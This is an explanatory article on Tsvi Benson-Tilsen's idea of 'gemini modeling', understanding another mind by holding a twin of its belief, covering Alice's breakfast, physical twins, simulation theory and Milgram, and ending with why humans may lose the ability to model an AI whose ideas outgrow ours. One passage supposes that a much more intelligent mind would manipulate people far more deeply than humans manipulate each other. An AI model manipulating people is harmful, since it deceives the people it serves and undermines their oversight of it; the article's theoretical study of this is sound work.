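# Gemini modeling: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on understanding another mind by holding a twin of its parts

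## Alice's breakfast and the falling tree: what gemini modeling is

Gemini modeling is a way of understanding something by having another instance of it, or of part of it, in oneself. The usual example is understanding another person's belief. To work out what a friend will do if she thinks the shop is shut, we think "the shop is shut" ourselves and follow the thought to its consequences. The term comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Gemini modeling* (2022), and "gemini" is Latin for "twins".

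Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who has worked on the foundations of rational agency and who in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. Mother Jones (2026) reported that he spent seven years on the AI problem and founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos.

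Benson-Tilsen finished the essay on 17 June 2022 and put it on his blog that August. In January 2023 he posted it to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and it also appeared on the related Alignment Forum. The essay is about minds in general and mentions AI only in a short remark about theorem-proving programs. Its name is unrelated to Google's Gemini models. Google says the twins in its models' name are two of its research teams, which merged in April 2023, well after the essay came out. One reader advised Benson-Tilsen to rename his idea because of the coincidence.

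### Alice and the tree

Benson-Tilsen begins with two things we might want to explain or predict. The first is a tree. We might want to know how big it is, what we could make from it, and where it will land depending on where we cut it. The second is a woman called Alice at breakfast. Alice usually eats Cheerios. This morning she comes downstairs but doesn't get out a bowl, spoon or milk, and doesn't go near the cereal cupboard. Then she sees green bananas on the counter, gets out the bowl, spoon and milk, and takes a box of Cheerios from the cupboard.

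Alice likes Cheerios but believed there were none left. She inferred from the green bananas that Bob had been to the grocery store and had probably bought cereal, so there were Cheerios in the cupboard after all. We reach this explanation by asking what would make us behave as Alice did, and in doing so we think the same thing we attribute to her: "There are Cheerios in the cupboard." That is a proposition, something that can be true or false and that more than one person can believe. Alice has one instance of it in her mind and we have another in ours.

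With the tree, we instead picture its height and shape, estimate where its weight lies, and perhaps apply some physics. The pictured tree tips over under imagined forces much as the real tree would. But the picture contains no wood and weighs nothing, and no part of the tree has a second instance in us.

The explanation of Alice could be wrong. A reader joked in the comments that Alice had wanted a banana for a change, found that they weren't ripe and fell back on the cereal, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a reasonable interpretation. So having a twin of a belief doesn't guarantee that the other person holds it. But the rival explanation also uses a proposition that we can think just as Alice would, "Those bananas aren't ripe", and we still have to infer from ordinary evidence which proposition she had in mind.

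### The definition

*Gemini modeling* defines a gemini model using three symbols. X is a thing, Xp is a part or aspect of X, and [Xp] is somebody's model of that part. Within X, Xp has a context in which its "thingness" can show itself. [Xp] is a gemini model if that same thingness can show itself through [Xp] "as fully and naturally" as it does through Xp. As a rough analogy, Benson-Tilsen says that Xp is to its context in X as [Xp] is to its context in the modeler. In the two opening cases, the symbols stand for the following.

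| | Alice | The tree |
|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | the tree |
| Xp | her belief that there are Cheerios in the cupboard | its weight and shape, as they affect how it falls |
| [Xp] | the same proposition, as we think it | our mental picture of that weight and shape |
| Context of Xp in X | her liking for cereal, her other beliefs, her reasoning, what she does next | wood, branches, roots, termites, the ground |
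| Context of [Xp] in us | our own likings, beliefs, reasoning and plans | what we know of physics, memories of things toppling |
| Does the analogy hold? | yes, closely | only in outline |

Benson-Tilsen explains the word "thingness" in the definition in a companion essay, *The Thingness of Things* (2022). In his account, one item refers to another if minds that think about the first tend to think about the second soon afterwards. A thing is a region where these references are dense, and where finding some of them is good evidence that there are more. For example, someone who notices that dogs, mice and lions are all warm, furry and four-limbed can correctly predict that they share other features, such as a spine and a spleen. The number seven is also a thing, though not a physical one, because thinking about counting to seven, adding seven or repeating a process seven times tends to lead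 to thinking about the others. An arbitrarily shaped patch of a large wall is hardly a thing, because it has almost no such references. Benson-Tilsen dislikes that this account rests on what minds do, which makes thingness look subjective.

A gemini model of Alice's belief is, roughly, a version of it that leads us to the same further connections as hers does, and just as easily, when we follow it up. "Naturally" means without obstacle, in a way that the surroundings already support. "Context" includes what feeds into an element of a mind (a belief, a concept, a skill, a goal), what supports it, what constrains it, what uses it has and what follows from it. Benson-Tilsen calls both words pre-theoretic, meaning that he relies on their everyday meanings and hasn't yet made them exact, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about a borderline case.

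He does give "context" one stricter sense, which includes whatever has to be in place for Xp to be fully what it is. A proposition, for instance, needs deduction. In a mind that couldn't draw conclusions, nothing would follow from "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" or count against it, so it would be little more than a string of words. A proposition also needs someone who investigates whether it is true. When we think about Alice's belief, we supply all of this without noticing, because we deduce and check things anyway. We supply nothing comparable for the tree's weight. The weight in our picture doesn't press down on termite-eaten wood, hold up dead branches, or sink into the ground.

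Benson-Tilsen places an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs mechanically, in a grey zone between these cases. The program places a proposition inside a logical theory, with a procedure for seeking the truth, but it does not connect the proposition with caring about anything, the way Alice's mind connects the Cheerios with breakfast. He concedes that the example clarifies little, except that some context is necessary.

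### Twins, empathy and representations

Benson-Tilsen agrees that empathy is at work in the Alice case. In what he calls empathic modeling, we tune ourselves to be like another agent in some respects and then ask what we would do. Alice may make different tradeoffs, have sharper senses and know things that we don't, and the method still works as long as those differences don't spoil the prediction. A twin has to be a closer match, but a proposition can meet that standard. The sentence about the Cheerios, with its grammar and its immediate implications, can be roughly identical in two people who are otherwise very different.

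Benson-Tilsen suggests, with a "maybe", that empathic modeling can happen without gemini modeling. Suppose we do an impression of a silly friend by making ourselves sillier and seeing what comes out. The result may be quite accurate, yet we need not have a second instance of any particular belief or goal of the friend's. Silliness also differs from a belief when we ask what would happen if things were otherwise. We can sensibly ask what Alice would do if she believed that the cupboard was empty, and we could even make her believe it by lying to her. With silliness, it makes more sense to ask what else is likely to be true of someone, given that they are silly, than to ask what would happen if we changed only their silliness.

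We can even take an empathic view of a tree, asking where we would send our roots for a drink or which parts we would strengthen to hold ourselves up. Strictly, Benson-Tilsen says, we are then modeling the evolution of the species and some of the workings of the individual tree, since those are what "look for" shapes that help the tree reproduce. He thinks it is a stretch, and perhaps a mistake, to say that this gives us twins of evolution's goals and beliefs. Evolution does not pursue a goal or draw out the implications of a belief the way a person does, so the context is wrong. He leaves open whether trees have some narrower and poorer kind of "belief" that we could twin.

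Among humans, it is mostly gemini modeling that depends on empathy. To see what follows from a belief, or from caring about something, we have to combine it with our own capacity to want things and act on them. We could hardly get from "there are Cheerios" to the bowl and the spoon without putting ourselves in the place of someone who wants breakfast.

A representation describes some aspects of a thing without being the same sort of thing, as our picture of the tree does. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the difference with the sentence "When I think of an apple, there's an apple in my head," which, taken literally, confuses an apple with a thought. We can say that we believe the same thing as Alice without any such confusion. Our version of the tree's weight is an abstraction, which leaves out some features of the original, but our version of Alice's belief is not.

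The roles also differ. Alice's belief plays the same role in her as ours does in us, but our picture of the tree's weight plays a very different role in us from the one the weight plays in the tree. If two people look at the same tree, their pictures of it play much the same role in each of them, so the pictures are twins of each other, although neither is a twin of anything in the tree.

### Recognition, translation and access

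People often explain someone's behavior by finding something they already have in themselves. Suppose a man points at a pair of boots with a spiky, spinning piece on each heel and nods, then points at a pair without it and shakes his head, and keeps doing this with other pairs. An onlooker soon understands what he means, whether or not she thinks of the word "spurs". She already had the concept and only needed the pointing to work out which of her concepts to use. She could have come up with the same performance herself. Benson-Tilsen calls this recognition and says it often accompanies gemini modeling.

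He treats translation the same way. In monolingual fieldwork, a linguist works with a speaker of an unknown language without any shared vocabulary. The linguist has to connect the speaker's words with concepts, find those concepts in his own mind, and then put them into his own words. Presumably this works only if the linguist has the concept or can form it, a limit that matters later when Benson-Tilsen turns to AI.

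Once we have a twin, we can explore it by thinking, without looking at Alice again. We can ask what follows from there being Cheerios in the cupboard, what would show it to be false, and what someone who likes Cheerios should do about it. We can also clarify the terms, such as whether an almost empty box counts. This tells us what conclusions Alice could draw, but not whether she has drawn them yet.

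A representation gives us much less. Thinking further about our picture of the tree leads us to force equals mass times acceleration, calculus, how loads travel through a structure, and buildings that stand up in a similar way, all of which is knowledge about physical objects in general. To learn anything else about this particular tree, such as whether termites have hollowed out the trunk, we have to go back and investigate the tree. *Gemini modeling* describes this contrast in terms of "access". Our picture gives us access to only a few aspects of the tree, while a twin of Alice's belief gives us the same access to the proposition that Alice has. Benson-Tilsen also answers the objection that a good enough picture of the tree would give us as much access as a twin, and offers some examples of physical twins.

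### A reader's summary and a correction

A reader suggested in the comments that one agent, A, models another, B, by inserting a suitable element into a suitable slot in A's own mind, so that the relevant connections between the original element and the rest of B's mind have counterparts in A's. Benson-Tilsen replied, "Basically, yeah," but added a correction on a point he said he didn't fully understand himself. A has to provide enough connections to make the twin the same sort of thing as the original, rather than match any specific set of connections. If the original is a belief, A must give the twin the role of a belief. And if A and B each looked into the matter further, the two elements should unfold into the same thing as they take on their implications and effects.

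The correction excludes some cases that the summary might allow. For example, someone could memorize a list of what Alice does when she believes that there is cereal: she gets a bowl, a spoon, milk and the box. Each item matches a real connection in Alice, but the list doesn't help predict what she will do if the milk has gone sour. Someone who thinks the proposition along with Alice can see that she might eat the Cheerios dry or send Bob back to the store.

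The discussion then moved to category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures using objects and the arrows between them. One reader suggested treating each mind as a category whose objects are the elements the mind could have, with a map from each element of B to the one in the same position in A. This brought out a distinction that is easy to miss when using the word "twin", between A believing that there are Cheerios and A only modeling B as believing it. The reader wanted the two elements to fill the same roles without being identical. But the proposal remains a sketch because the reader couldn't say what the arrows were, and they would have to express what it is for one thought to lead to another.

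## Is a twin different from a very good model? A second tree, a gene in a mouse and a replica engine

Benson-Tilsen applies his definition of a twin to physical things as well as thoughts. His examples include a second tree, a gene in a mouse and a replica engine, where people would usually speak of a simulation. We can examine a physical twin's surroundings and check what they lack.

### Wood, DNA and gasoline

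To find out where a tree will land, we could find another tree of similar size and shape, cut it the same way and watch. *Gemini modeling* counts this second tree as a gemini model of the first. As it falls, its fibers twist and snap, its cellulose buckles and its bark bursts. Our mental picture of a toppling rod has no parts that could do this. The second tree's weight also acts together with wood, roots and soil, as the first tree's does. But the second tree lacks whatever is peculiar to the first tree and its location, such as termites in the trunk or the slope of the ground.

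Benson-Tilsen argues that a gemini model is more than a pair of trees because it needs a modeler. The two things needn't be exactly alike, but they and their surroundings must be similar enough for the modeler to get at the whole of the thing being modeled. The words "in oneself" have to be read loosely here, since the second tree is in the woods and not in us.

Splicing a human gene into a mouse embryo is another loose fit for gemini modeling, because the scientist does the modeling and the mouse hosts the twin. A segment of DNA on its own has the right chemical letters but none of the gene's usual effects. A PCR machine, which copies DNA in a tube, supplies only what copying needs. A bacterium supplies more, because it can make proteins from DNA. But many human genes contain introns, which our cells cut out before making the protein and bacteria can't process properly. In the mouse embryo,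 other genes turn the human gene up and down, it acts at particular times and places as the embryo grows, and its protein helps the animal's body work. The gene still has no role in the evolution of mice, and Benson-Tilsen calls the result a "weird partial twinning".

A replica of a car's engine, run on a workbench with gasoline and electricity, is a partial twin. It runs, but without the vibration, airflow, heat and changing demands of a real drive. If we put the replica in a car and drive it around, it gets those as well. Benson-Tilsen concludes that gemini modeling comes in degrees, with the true twin at one extreme. How much of the context we have to copy depends on what we are modeling. An engine doesn't adapt, so we must arrange its surroundings precisely, while something more robust can turn out much the same in surroundings that differ in detail. The automated theorem prover is also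 partway along this scale, since it supplies deduction but no wants or plans.

Benson-Tilsen came to doubt his last physical case, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel. He first wrote that the tunnel provided enough context "for a wing to be a wing", then added that he was no longer sure and didn't know how to think about design. The tunnel supplies moving air, so the lift on a test wing is real, but it doesn't supply the rest of the airplane, a pilot or a turn. He doesn't explain his doubt, but one possible reason is that the brothers were testing shapes to choose one. Most of those shapes never flew, so those test wings had no original to be twins of.

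### The objection that a twin is only a better model

If twinning comes in degrees, a twin may just be the most accurate kind of model. We could keep adding details to our picture of the first tree, such as the termites, the grain of the wood, the soil and the wind, until it predicted everything the tree does. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection himself and concedes that a much better model would "blur the distinction somewhat".

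His reply depends on convergence, the tendency of some things to take the same form in different minds or settings. The belief "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" is convergent because it gets its meaning from a kind of mental context that other people also have, and anyone can check the same cupboard to see whether it is true. Alice may be as complicated as any tree, but we can still pick this one belief out of her and have it mean the same in us. The effect of the tree's weight, by contrast, depends on rot, roots, neighboring branches and last week's rain, and a small change in any of these could alter where the tree lands. To model the tree very accurately, we would have to model much of its surroundings too. Benson-Tilsen allows that a tree, being alive, has some convergence, which makes it easier to model.

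The reply explains why a twin of a belief is easy to make and an equally good model of a tree is hard to make. It doesn't show that such a model of a tree, if we had one, would be anything other than a twin. Convergence only lets us make a twin while copying less of the context. It isn't what makes something a twin, because the felled second tree is a twin of something that hardly converges at all.

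The second tree suggests a better answer to the objection. Suppose it is rotten inside and the first tree is sound. It may then fall in a very different direction from the first, while a forester with a tape measure and some arithmetic predicts the first tree's fall correctly. The rotten tree is still closer to being a twin, even though the forester's model is more accurate. The advantage of a twin is that we can use it to answer new questions, such as what happens if we cut from the other side, without first working out everything the answer depends on.

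Benson-Tilsen thinks the distinction matters more when what we are modeling can also model us. We can imagine a perfect model of a tree and its surroundings. But we can't completely understand ourselves, or someone who knows everything we know, because that person's knowledge would include our own attempts to understand them. In such cases, he suggests, most of what we can model may be what we can twin.

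Benson-Tilsen says only that "Löbian cooperation" might turn out to be a stark case of gemini modeling. Two programs play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. Neither has to run a full copy of the other, because each can reason about a program that reasons as it does.

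### Two tensions

Benson-Tilsen lists several features that tend to go with gemini modeling and admits that some of them conflict. For example, convergence conflicts with his claim that a twin is not an abstraction. The parts of a belief that are most likely to be the same in two minds are often the parts that remain once we drop what is peculiar to each. Alice's belief about the Cheerios might come with an image of a crushed yellow box and some annoyance at Bob. If our twin has to include those, the belief no longer converges, but leaving them out means abstracting from what is in Alice's head.

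He doesn't resolve this. The natural answer is that we have a twin of the proposition, not of Alice's whole state of mind, since leaving out the crushed box takes nothing away from the proposition. But then the twin helps us understand Alice only as far as the proposition explains what she does.

The other conflict concerns the modeler. Thinking in propositions is part of what we are, and we use that ability without examining it when we model Alice's belief. It is hard to study something from a distance while using it this way. Yet Benson-Tilsen also claims that twins let us ask more what-if questions, which seem to need that distance. For example, he thinks it makes sense to ask what a car would do if its engine had 10% more torque, but much less sense to ask how making a tree 10% taller would affect the tree itself.

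The conflict becomes less serious if we separate a belief from the reasoning that works on it. We can swap "there are Cheerios" for "there are no Cheerios" and reason from there. It is much harder to work out what Alice would do if she reasoned in a way we never do, because we have only our own reasoning to run. If this is right, twins should mislead us when other people's minds are working differently from ours at that moment. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about failures of this kind since at least the 1990s.

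### The suspension bridge and the spare heart

Their debate, which *Gemini modeling* doesn't cite, is about how we understand other people. According to "theory-theory", we rely on a mostly unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, while according to simulation theory, we use our own minds as models of other people's.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, defend theory-theory but explain the alternative with an airplane analogy. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a model plane in a wind tunnel and watch it. If she only imagines the model in the tunnel, she has nothing to observe, so she needs stored knowledge of planes to guide her imagination. When we imagine a person, however, we have a real human mind available, our own. We could give it pretend beliefs and desires, stop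 it from acting on them, and see what it decides. This is very close to Benson-Tilsen's contrast between Alice and the tree.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already questioned this contrast in his essay *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). When we imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, whether we picture ourselves swaying or standing firm depends on what physics we know. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives his argument and the replies.

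Alvin Goldman, a defender of simulation theory, answered by distinguishing theory-driven from process-driven simulation. To simulate something very unlike ourselves, such as a bridge, we need a theory to predict what happens next. To simulate something like ourselves, we can run a similar process, which produces the next step whether or not we know how it works. Frank Jackson later objected that we must then assume that other people resemble us, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. One reply is that the resemblance only has to exist, and we don't have to assume it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, goes further and proposes that we start with the same inputs for ourselves and others and correct errors afterwards, which would make such an assumption largely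 unnecessary.

Jane Heal, who helped to introduce simulation theory in 1986, saw a different problem. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagines that we predict other people's heartbeats by experimenting on a spare heart we carry. We hear that someone has climbed three flights of stairs, give the spare heart suitable inputs, and it beats 120 times a minute. On the account of unconscious knowledge that Heal was using, we have a theory if, for each of its statements, something in us has a causal role that matches the statement's logical role. The heart meets this test because its size, layout and muscle strength each affect a whole group of predictions, and an operation that altered one of them would change that group together, as if we had revised an axiom. So by owning the heart, we have a theory of hearts. Robins likewise argues that Goldman's process-driven simulation is a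 form of theory-theory.

A spare heart is surely a twin, so Heal's argument also applies to gemini modeling. It implies that you can have both a twin of something and a theory of it. Benson-Tilsen can accept this, because he contrasts models that are the same sort of thing as the original with models that aren't. But he can't then defend gemini modeling by saying that it works without a theory.

### Heal's co-cognition

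Heal escapes the problem by giving up the comparison with organs. She holds that thinking about someone's thought extends thinking about the subject of that thought. To see what follows from Alice's belief about cereal, we think about cereal. Heal compares this with wondering "what if it rains?", which uses the same ability as judging that it is raining, with something added. She later called the idea "co-cognition", and *Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich, 1998) quotes her explaining it as simply "thinking about the same subject matter".

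Co-cognition is the position in this debate closest to gemini modeling, and Alice's breakfast would illustrate either. But Heal separates thoughts from hearts, while Benson-Tilsen puts beliefs, genes and engines on one scale. There is a good reason to separate them, which is that we can usually see why one thought leads to the next, whereas with a heart or an engine we have to run the twin and observe the result. Owning a replica doesn't tell us why an engine stalls.

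Heal also limits simulation to cases where one thought leads to another for a reason. If a friend takes a drug, we need information about the drug to predict what state of mind it will put her in. We could take the drug ourselves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this wouldn't count as mental simulation. It presumably would count as twinning for Benson-Tilsen, since our body would give the drug much the same context as hers does.

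Nichols and Stich argue that we can sometimes predict someone's thoughts about a subject we can't think about ourselves. They imagine an atheist, Jack, who knows nothing about Pam's religion. He hears that Pam believes Sam's karma "has been prigilated to his nsisim". After hearing enough of her other beliefs, which also mean nothing to him, he can work out that she will believe Sam is going to lose something called his Clear. Jack has no twin of these thoughts because he can't think them himself, but he shares their logic. In another case, he doesn't understand even the logical words. He knows only that people who have held one pattern of symbols for more than three days come to hold another, and he can still make a correct prediction. Nichols and Stich accept that in ordinary life we would be lost without co-cognition.

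They also point out that Pam and Sam could predict each other's religious beliefs even if their shared religion were entirely false. Benson-Tilsen bases his reply about convergence partly on the fact that propositions aim at truth, but two people can also have twin beliefs because they learned the same mistakes.

### Predicting Milgram's experiment

If we model other people by running the same kind of mind, we shouldn't need to know how that mind works. An engineer with a good scale model and wind tunnel gets the right answer even if her theory of flight is wrong. So critics of simulation theory look for behavior that surprises nearly everyone.

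Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that our errors about other people lean in particular directions, as they would if we were using a slightly wrong theory. If we slide a toy inner tube down a scale model of a spiral waterslide to predict where a real one will land, any mistakes will scatter on both sides of the right spot. But many people who draw the path from their own idea of motion make the same mistake, because they think the tube keeps curving after it leaves the slide. When we predict other people, we generally expect them to be more rational than they are and, in some settings, such as when spouses share out credit and blame, more self-serving than they are.

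One of her examples is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) describes it in detail. Milgram told 40 participants that they were helping to test how well a student learned word pairs, and told them to give the student an electric shock for each mistake. The shocks were fake, and the student was acting out growing distress. An experimenter urged the participants on, and 26 of the 40 (65%) continued to the strongest shock, 450 volts. Milgram also gave 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology a detailed description of the set-up and asked how many of 100 hypothetical participants would go that far. Their answers ranged from none to three.

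Short and Riggs reply that the seniors' simulations left out the pressure. The seniors were calm and had time to reflect, while the participants were taking orders from an authority figure. Fourteen participants laughed or smiled nervously, and three had uncontrollable seizures. The seniors were like someone testing the replica engine on a workbench. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, they could think what the participants thought, for example that the experimenter wanted them to go on, but in a context without the fear and deference that made the thought so powerful.

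This is plausible but an easy defense, since we can explain almost any wrong prediction by naming something the simulation left out. It would be more convincing if people predicted better once they had the missing context. Short and Riggs come close to showing this with a 1975 study by Lee Ross and colleagues, who told participants that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The participants went on believing this even after learning the results were bogus. Students who only heard about the study mostly failed to predict this, but observers who watched a whole session through a one-way mirror went on believing the bogus results too. So a bias can spread to someone close enough to the situation, although the study doesn't show that such a person then predicts others better. Milgram's hidden observers, who watched the sessions and knew the shocks were fake, were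 still astonished.

The results of an experiment by Ted Ruffman are harder to explain by missing pressure. A four-year-old and an adult watch someone move a bead, hidden from view, from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child knows that the bead is green. Asked what color the adult thinks it is, most children say red. A child who used her own mind as the model should say green, or say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe concludes that the children apply the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. Short and Riggs suggest instead that the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green to take the adult's view, and then can't answer "green" either, which leaves only red. Both accounts fit the children's answers.

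Saxe allows that a mixed account could explain all of these errors, and many researchers now favor one. In such an account, a theory of how minds work helps choose the pretend beliefs that a simulation starts from. Alice's breakfast fits this well, because we needed ordinary knowledge about Alice, Bob and grocery shopping to guess which belief she had, and only then could we think it ourselves and follow it to the cereal cupboard.

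## An AI whose thinking outgrows ours

We could hold a twin of Alice's belief about the Cheerios because we already had nearly everything around it in her mind: logic, hunger and some experience of kitchens. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen considered an AI that keeps gaining ideas humans lack. He argued that gemini modeling becomes harder as the AI's thinking moves away from ours, and may be impossible in the extreme case.

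### Coffee cups and walking

Benson-Tilsen wrote in January 2023 that people want advanced AI so that it can understand things we haven't yet understood. Such an AI has to gain novelty, meaning structure that is new to a mind and doesn't readily translate into what the mind already had. He calls this process a "voyage of novelty" and asks which parts of it humans could easily keep safe.

Some parts are safe because they hardly matter, such as knowledge of an obscure species of grass. Others are safe because they have a narrow use. Nobody can say exactly why the program AlphaZero makes a particular chess move, but all it does is play board games. Benson-Tilsen's main example, though, is the concept of a coffee cup, which we understand fully. If an AI thought about coffee cups just as we do, we could find out what it would do with a cracked one by thinking about cracked cups ourselves.

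Benson-Tilsen isn't sure this is possible in practice, because a mind can always change or extend its way of thinking about something. An AI might begin with our concept of a cup, learn a great deal about heat and ceramics, and end up using something quite different to think about cups. It might also have several separate ways of thinking about cups, which he calls "conceptual Doppelgängers". We would learn little about the others from a twin of one of them.

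He also distinguishes having a twin of something from being able to explain it. We can guess whether a friend will make it across an icy street by drawing on our own ability to walk, yet few of us could say how we walk. Benson-Tilsen calls whatever produces the walking "dark matter". We know it's there and can use our own version of it, but we don't know what it is.

A twin is of limited use for understanding a more capable mind. People understand each other well enough to manipulate each other a little, and Benson-Tilsen expects that a much more intelligent mind would use the same sort of ability to manipulate people far more deeply. Since we don't know how our own ability works, having it gives us little idea of what a stronger version could do.

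### How a twin goes out of date

Benson-Tilsen sorts novelty by how it relates to the mind that gains it, and illustrates the kinds by comparing a mind to a language. A new word is "endosystemic" because it fits in beside the existing words. A change in grammar is "diasystemic" because it alters how many existing words work together. Scientific jargon is "parasystemic" because it forms a tight system of its own, with loose ties to the rest of the language. A foreign language that speakers have just encountered is "ectosystemic" because it stays outside their language.

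These kinds overlap, and the same idea can be one kind for an AI and another for us. Benson-Tilsen counts symbolic algebra as diasystemic because writing an equation as x² − x + 1 = 0 instead of in words changes how one does mathematics generally. An AI that made a comparable advance would reorganize its thinking around it, while we might see only some of the results.

In March 2023, he described how this affects gemini modeling. Let E be an element of the AI's mind, and let C be the context in which E unfolds. To twin E, a person needs a context C′ that is similar enough to C. Suppose the AI gains a new idea, which becomes part of C. The person doesn't have this idea, so C′ stays the same and is now less like C. E then leads to something different in the AI than its twin does in the person. The AI may also change E, but the twin can fail even if E stays the same.

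The problem compounds because each new idea is hard for us to twin and is also part of the context for older ideas and for the next new ones. To get far beyond us, the AI would also have to change much faster than a person can, and its ideas would be suited to constantly shifting surroundings that we can't provide for a twin.

An observer may not notice any of this. New ideas often start out "inexplicit", meaning roughly that the mind can't yet pick them out and relate them to its other ideas, let alone explain them to anyone. Benson-Tilsen imagines listening to set theorists discuss "HOD mice" and the "constructible universe". We can tell they are reasoning, but we can't follow or check it. If they had invented a powerful new way of thinking that showed up first in their set theory, we would miss it and go on trusting our twins of their other thoughts.

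One of his examples is a piece of code that behaves differently because a function it calls has changed. He gives no numbers, but suppose a shop's program contains the line "total = price + tax(price)", where the tax function returns 10% of the price. An observer has exact copies of the line and the function. For a $50 item, the program and the copy both give $55. The shop then changes its function to return 20%. The line itself hasn't changed, but it now gives $60, while the observer's copy still gives $55.

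Benson-Tilsen adds that the implications of code also change when the code that calls it changes. Suppose the shop starts refusing any order above $58, and the observer knows about this rule but not about the new tax. He expects the $50 item to go through at $55, but the program calculates $60 and refuses it. Yet if he tests his copy on a $20 item and a $100 item, he correctly predicts that the program will accept the first and refuse the second. His predictions are wrong only for prices between about $48 and $53, so a twin can pass many tests even when it is out of date.

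Another of his examples is an agent that changes its decision theory, the rule that takes it from goals and beliefs to a choice. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice will cause. Betraying pays more whatever the copy does ($5 instead of $3, or $1 instead of nothing), so both betray and get $1 each. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it compares $3 with $1 and cooperates. Someone who had a twin of the agent's goal but reasoned causally would wrongly predict that the evidential agent betrays.

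The argument works only if the AI's new ideas affect the element we are twinning. If the shop adds a function that prints gift labels, the observer's copy of the line is as good as before. An AI with a strange new physics would presumably still agree with us that seven plus five is twelve, and mean much the same by it. Benson-Tilsen allows for this when he says that diasystemic novelty especially invalidates gemini modeling. He also thinks that whatever generates a mind's new ideas tends to be diasystemic, which would make the problem widespread, but he doesn't argue for this at any length.

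### What a successful twin would be worth

Benson-Tilsen still thinks gemini modeling, where feasible, gives us what he calls comprehensive understanding. We comprehend an element when we know it well enough that some of our conclusions about it will hold in a very wide range of future contexts. For instance, we can't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but we can guess that he will win.

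Most of our knowledge of other people's skills is less durable. Someone who hires a plumber may know that the plumber can fix a shutoff valve but can't soundproof a room. This knowledge covers only what the plumber can do now, so it goes out of date as the plumber learns. With a twin of one of the AI's elements, in the right context, we could work out what else the AI might do with that element, including uses it hasn't yet found.

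But Benson-Tilsen bases this durability on the context we share with the AI, and he also argues that the AI's context will change. A twin therefore prepares us much better for new questions about E than for new ideas around it. He suggests that to keep understanding the parts of a mind that continue to change, we may have to grow in ways analogous to its growth.

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a twin could work well enough in a context that is easier to acquire than the full one. The shop's program gives some reason for hope, because the observer needs only the current tax function and the $58 rule to predict what happens to an order. But the observer can find this out by reading the code to see what calls what. With a mind, we would first have to know which parts of C matter to E, and Benson-Tilsen points out that a single belief about the world may depend on very many other beliefs,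 pieces of evidence and habits of reasoning.

We can draw some conclusions about an AI without a twin. If the AI thinks in probabilities, we can expect the probabilities it gives to a statement and to its denial to add up to about one, whatever else it learns. But we can't infer from this which statements the AI will believe.

### Cognitive realms

This matters much less if capable minds end up thinking alike. Benson-Tilsen had already considered that possibility in *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), which he describes as especially speculative. A cognitive realm would be a way of thinking that differs fundamentally from others and has no limit on what it can come to understand. He isn't sure any exist. One possible example is evolution, which finds very effective designs without using anything like propositions. Another is a mind that believes whatever some authority tells it.

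One reason to expect realms is that the parts of a mind adapt to each other. If programmers on a project agree that functions must never alter their inputs, a function that does will break other code, which gives everyone more reason to keep the rule. Hebrew may have become regular in a similar way. Most of its roots have three letters, so its patterns of inflection assume three, which leads speakers to coin new roots with three. Small differences between minds might grow into large ones in this way. Mixing the resulting minds may not work, just as combining halves of two very good decks with very different styles in the card game Magic: The Gathering would probably make a much worse deck.

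On the other hand, every mind faces the same mathematical limits on what it can learn from evidence and how quickly it can solve problems. This seems a fairly weak reason to expect twins, since birds and airplanes face the same aerodynamics and fly very differently. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that many structures may converge on the same form in any mind as the mind understands them more usefully. That would help directly, because such convergence makes a twin of Alice's belief easy to have. He also mentions that one mind might do almost as well as any other at every task, but two minds could perform equally well and still be unable to understand each other.

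One comment replies from within the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research program on AI safety that Vanessa Kosoy describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The reply treats minds as learning algorithms. An algorithm's "semantics" covers what it learns, what data it gets and what counts as success. Its "syntax" is the set of hypotheses it can consider and the initial weight it gives each one. Agents with different semantics may not stay different, because many of them might change themselves on reflection. Nobody knows whether there is a universal syntax into which we could efficiently translate every other syntax that an algorithm can efficiently learn with.

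The commenter then argues that we mostly need to care about only our own realm. A syntax equivalent to the human brain's is arguably enough for superintelligence. And if we can come up with a learning algorithm, our own syntax can plausibly express whatever that algorithm's syntax can.

This might show that we could translate an AI's ideas into ours in principle, but not that anyone could do it in practice. Set theorists have the same kind of brain as the rest of us, and we still can't follow them without years of study. The argument also covers only algorithms that humans devise, and an AI might devise others. In his 2023 work, Benson-Tilsen writes that we can know how to make something grow without knowing how it thinks, which is a further answer to this comment, although he doesn't direct it there.

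### Concepts that people and language models share

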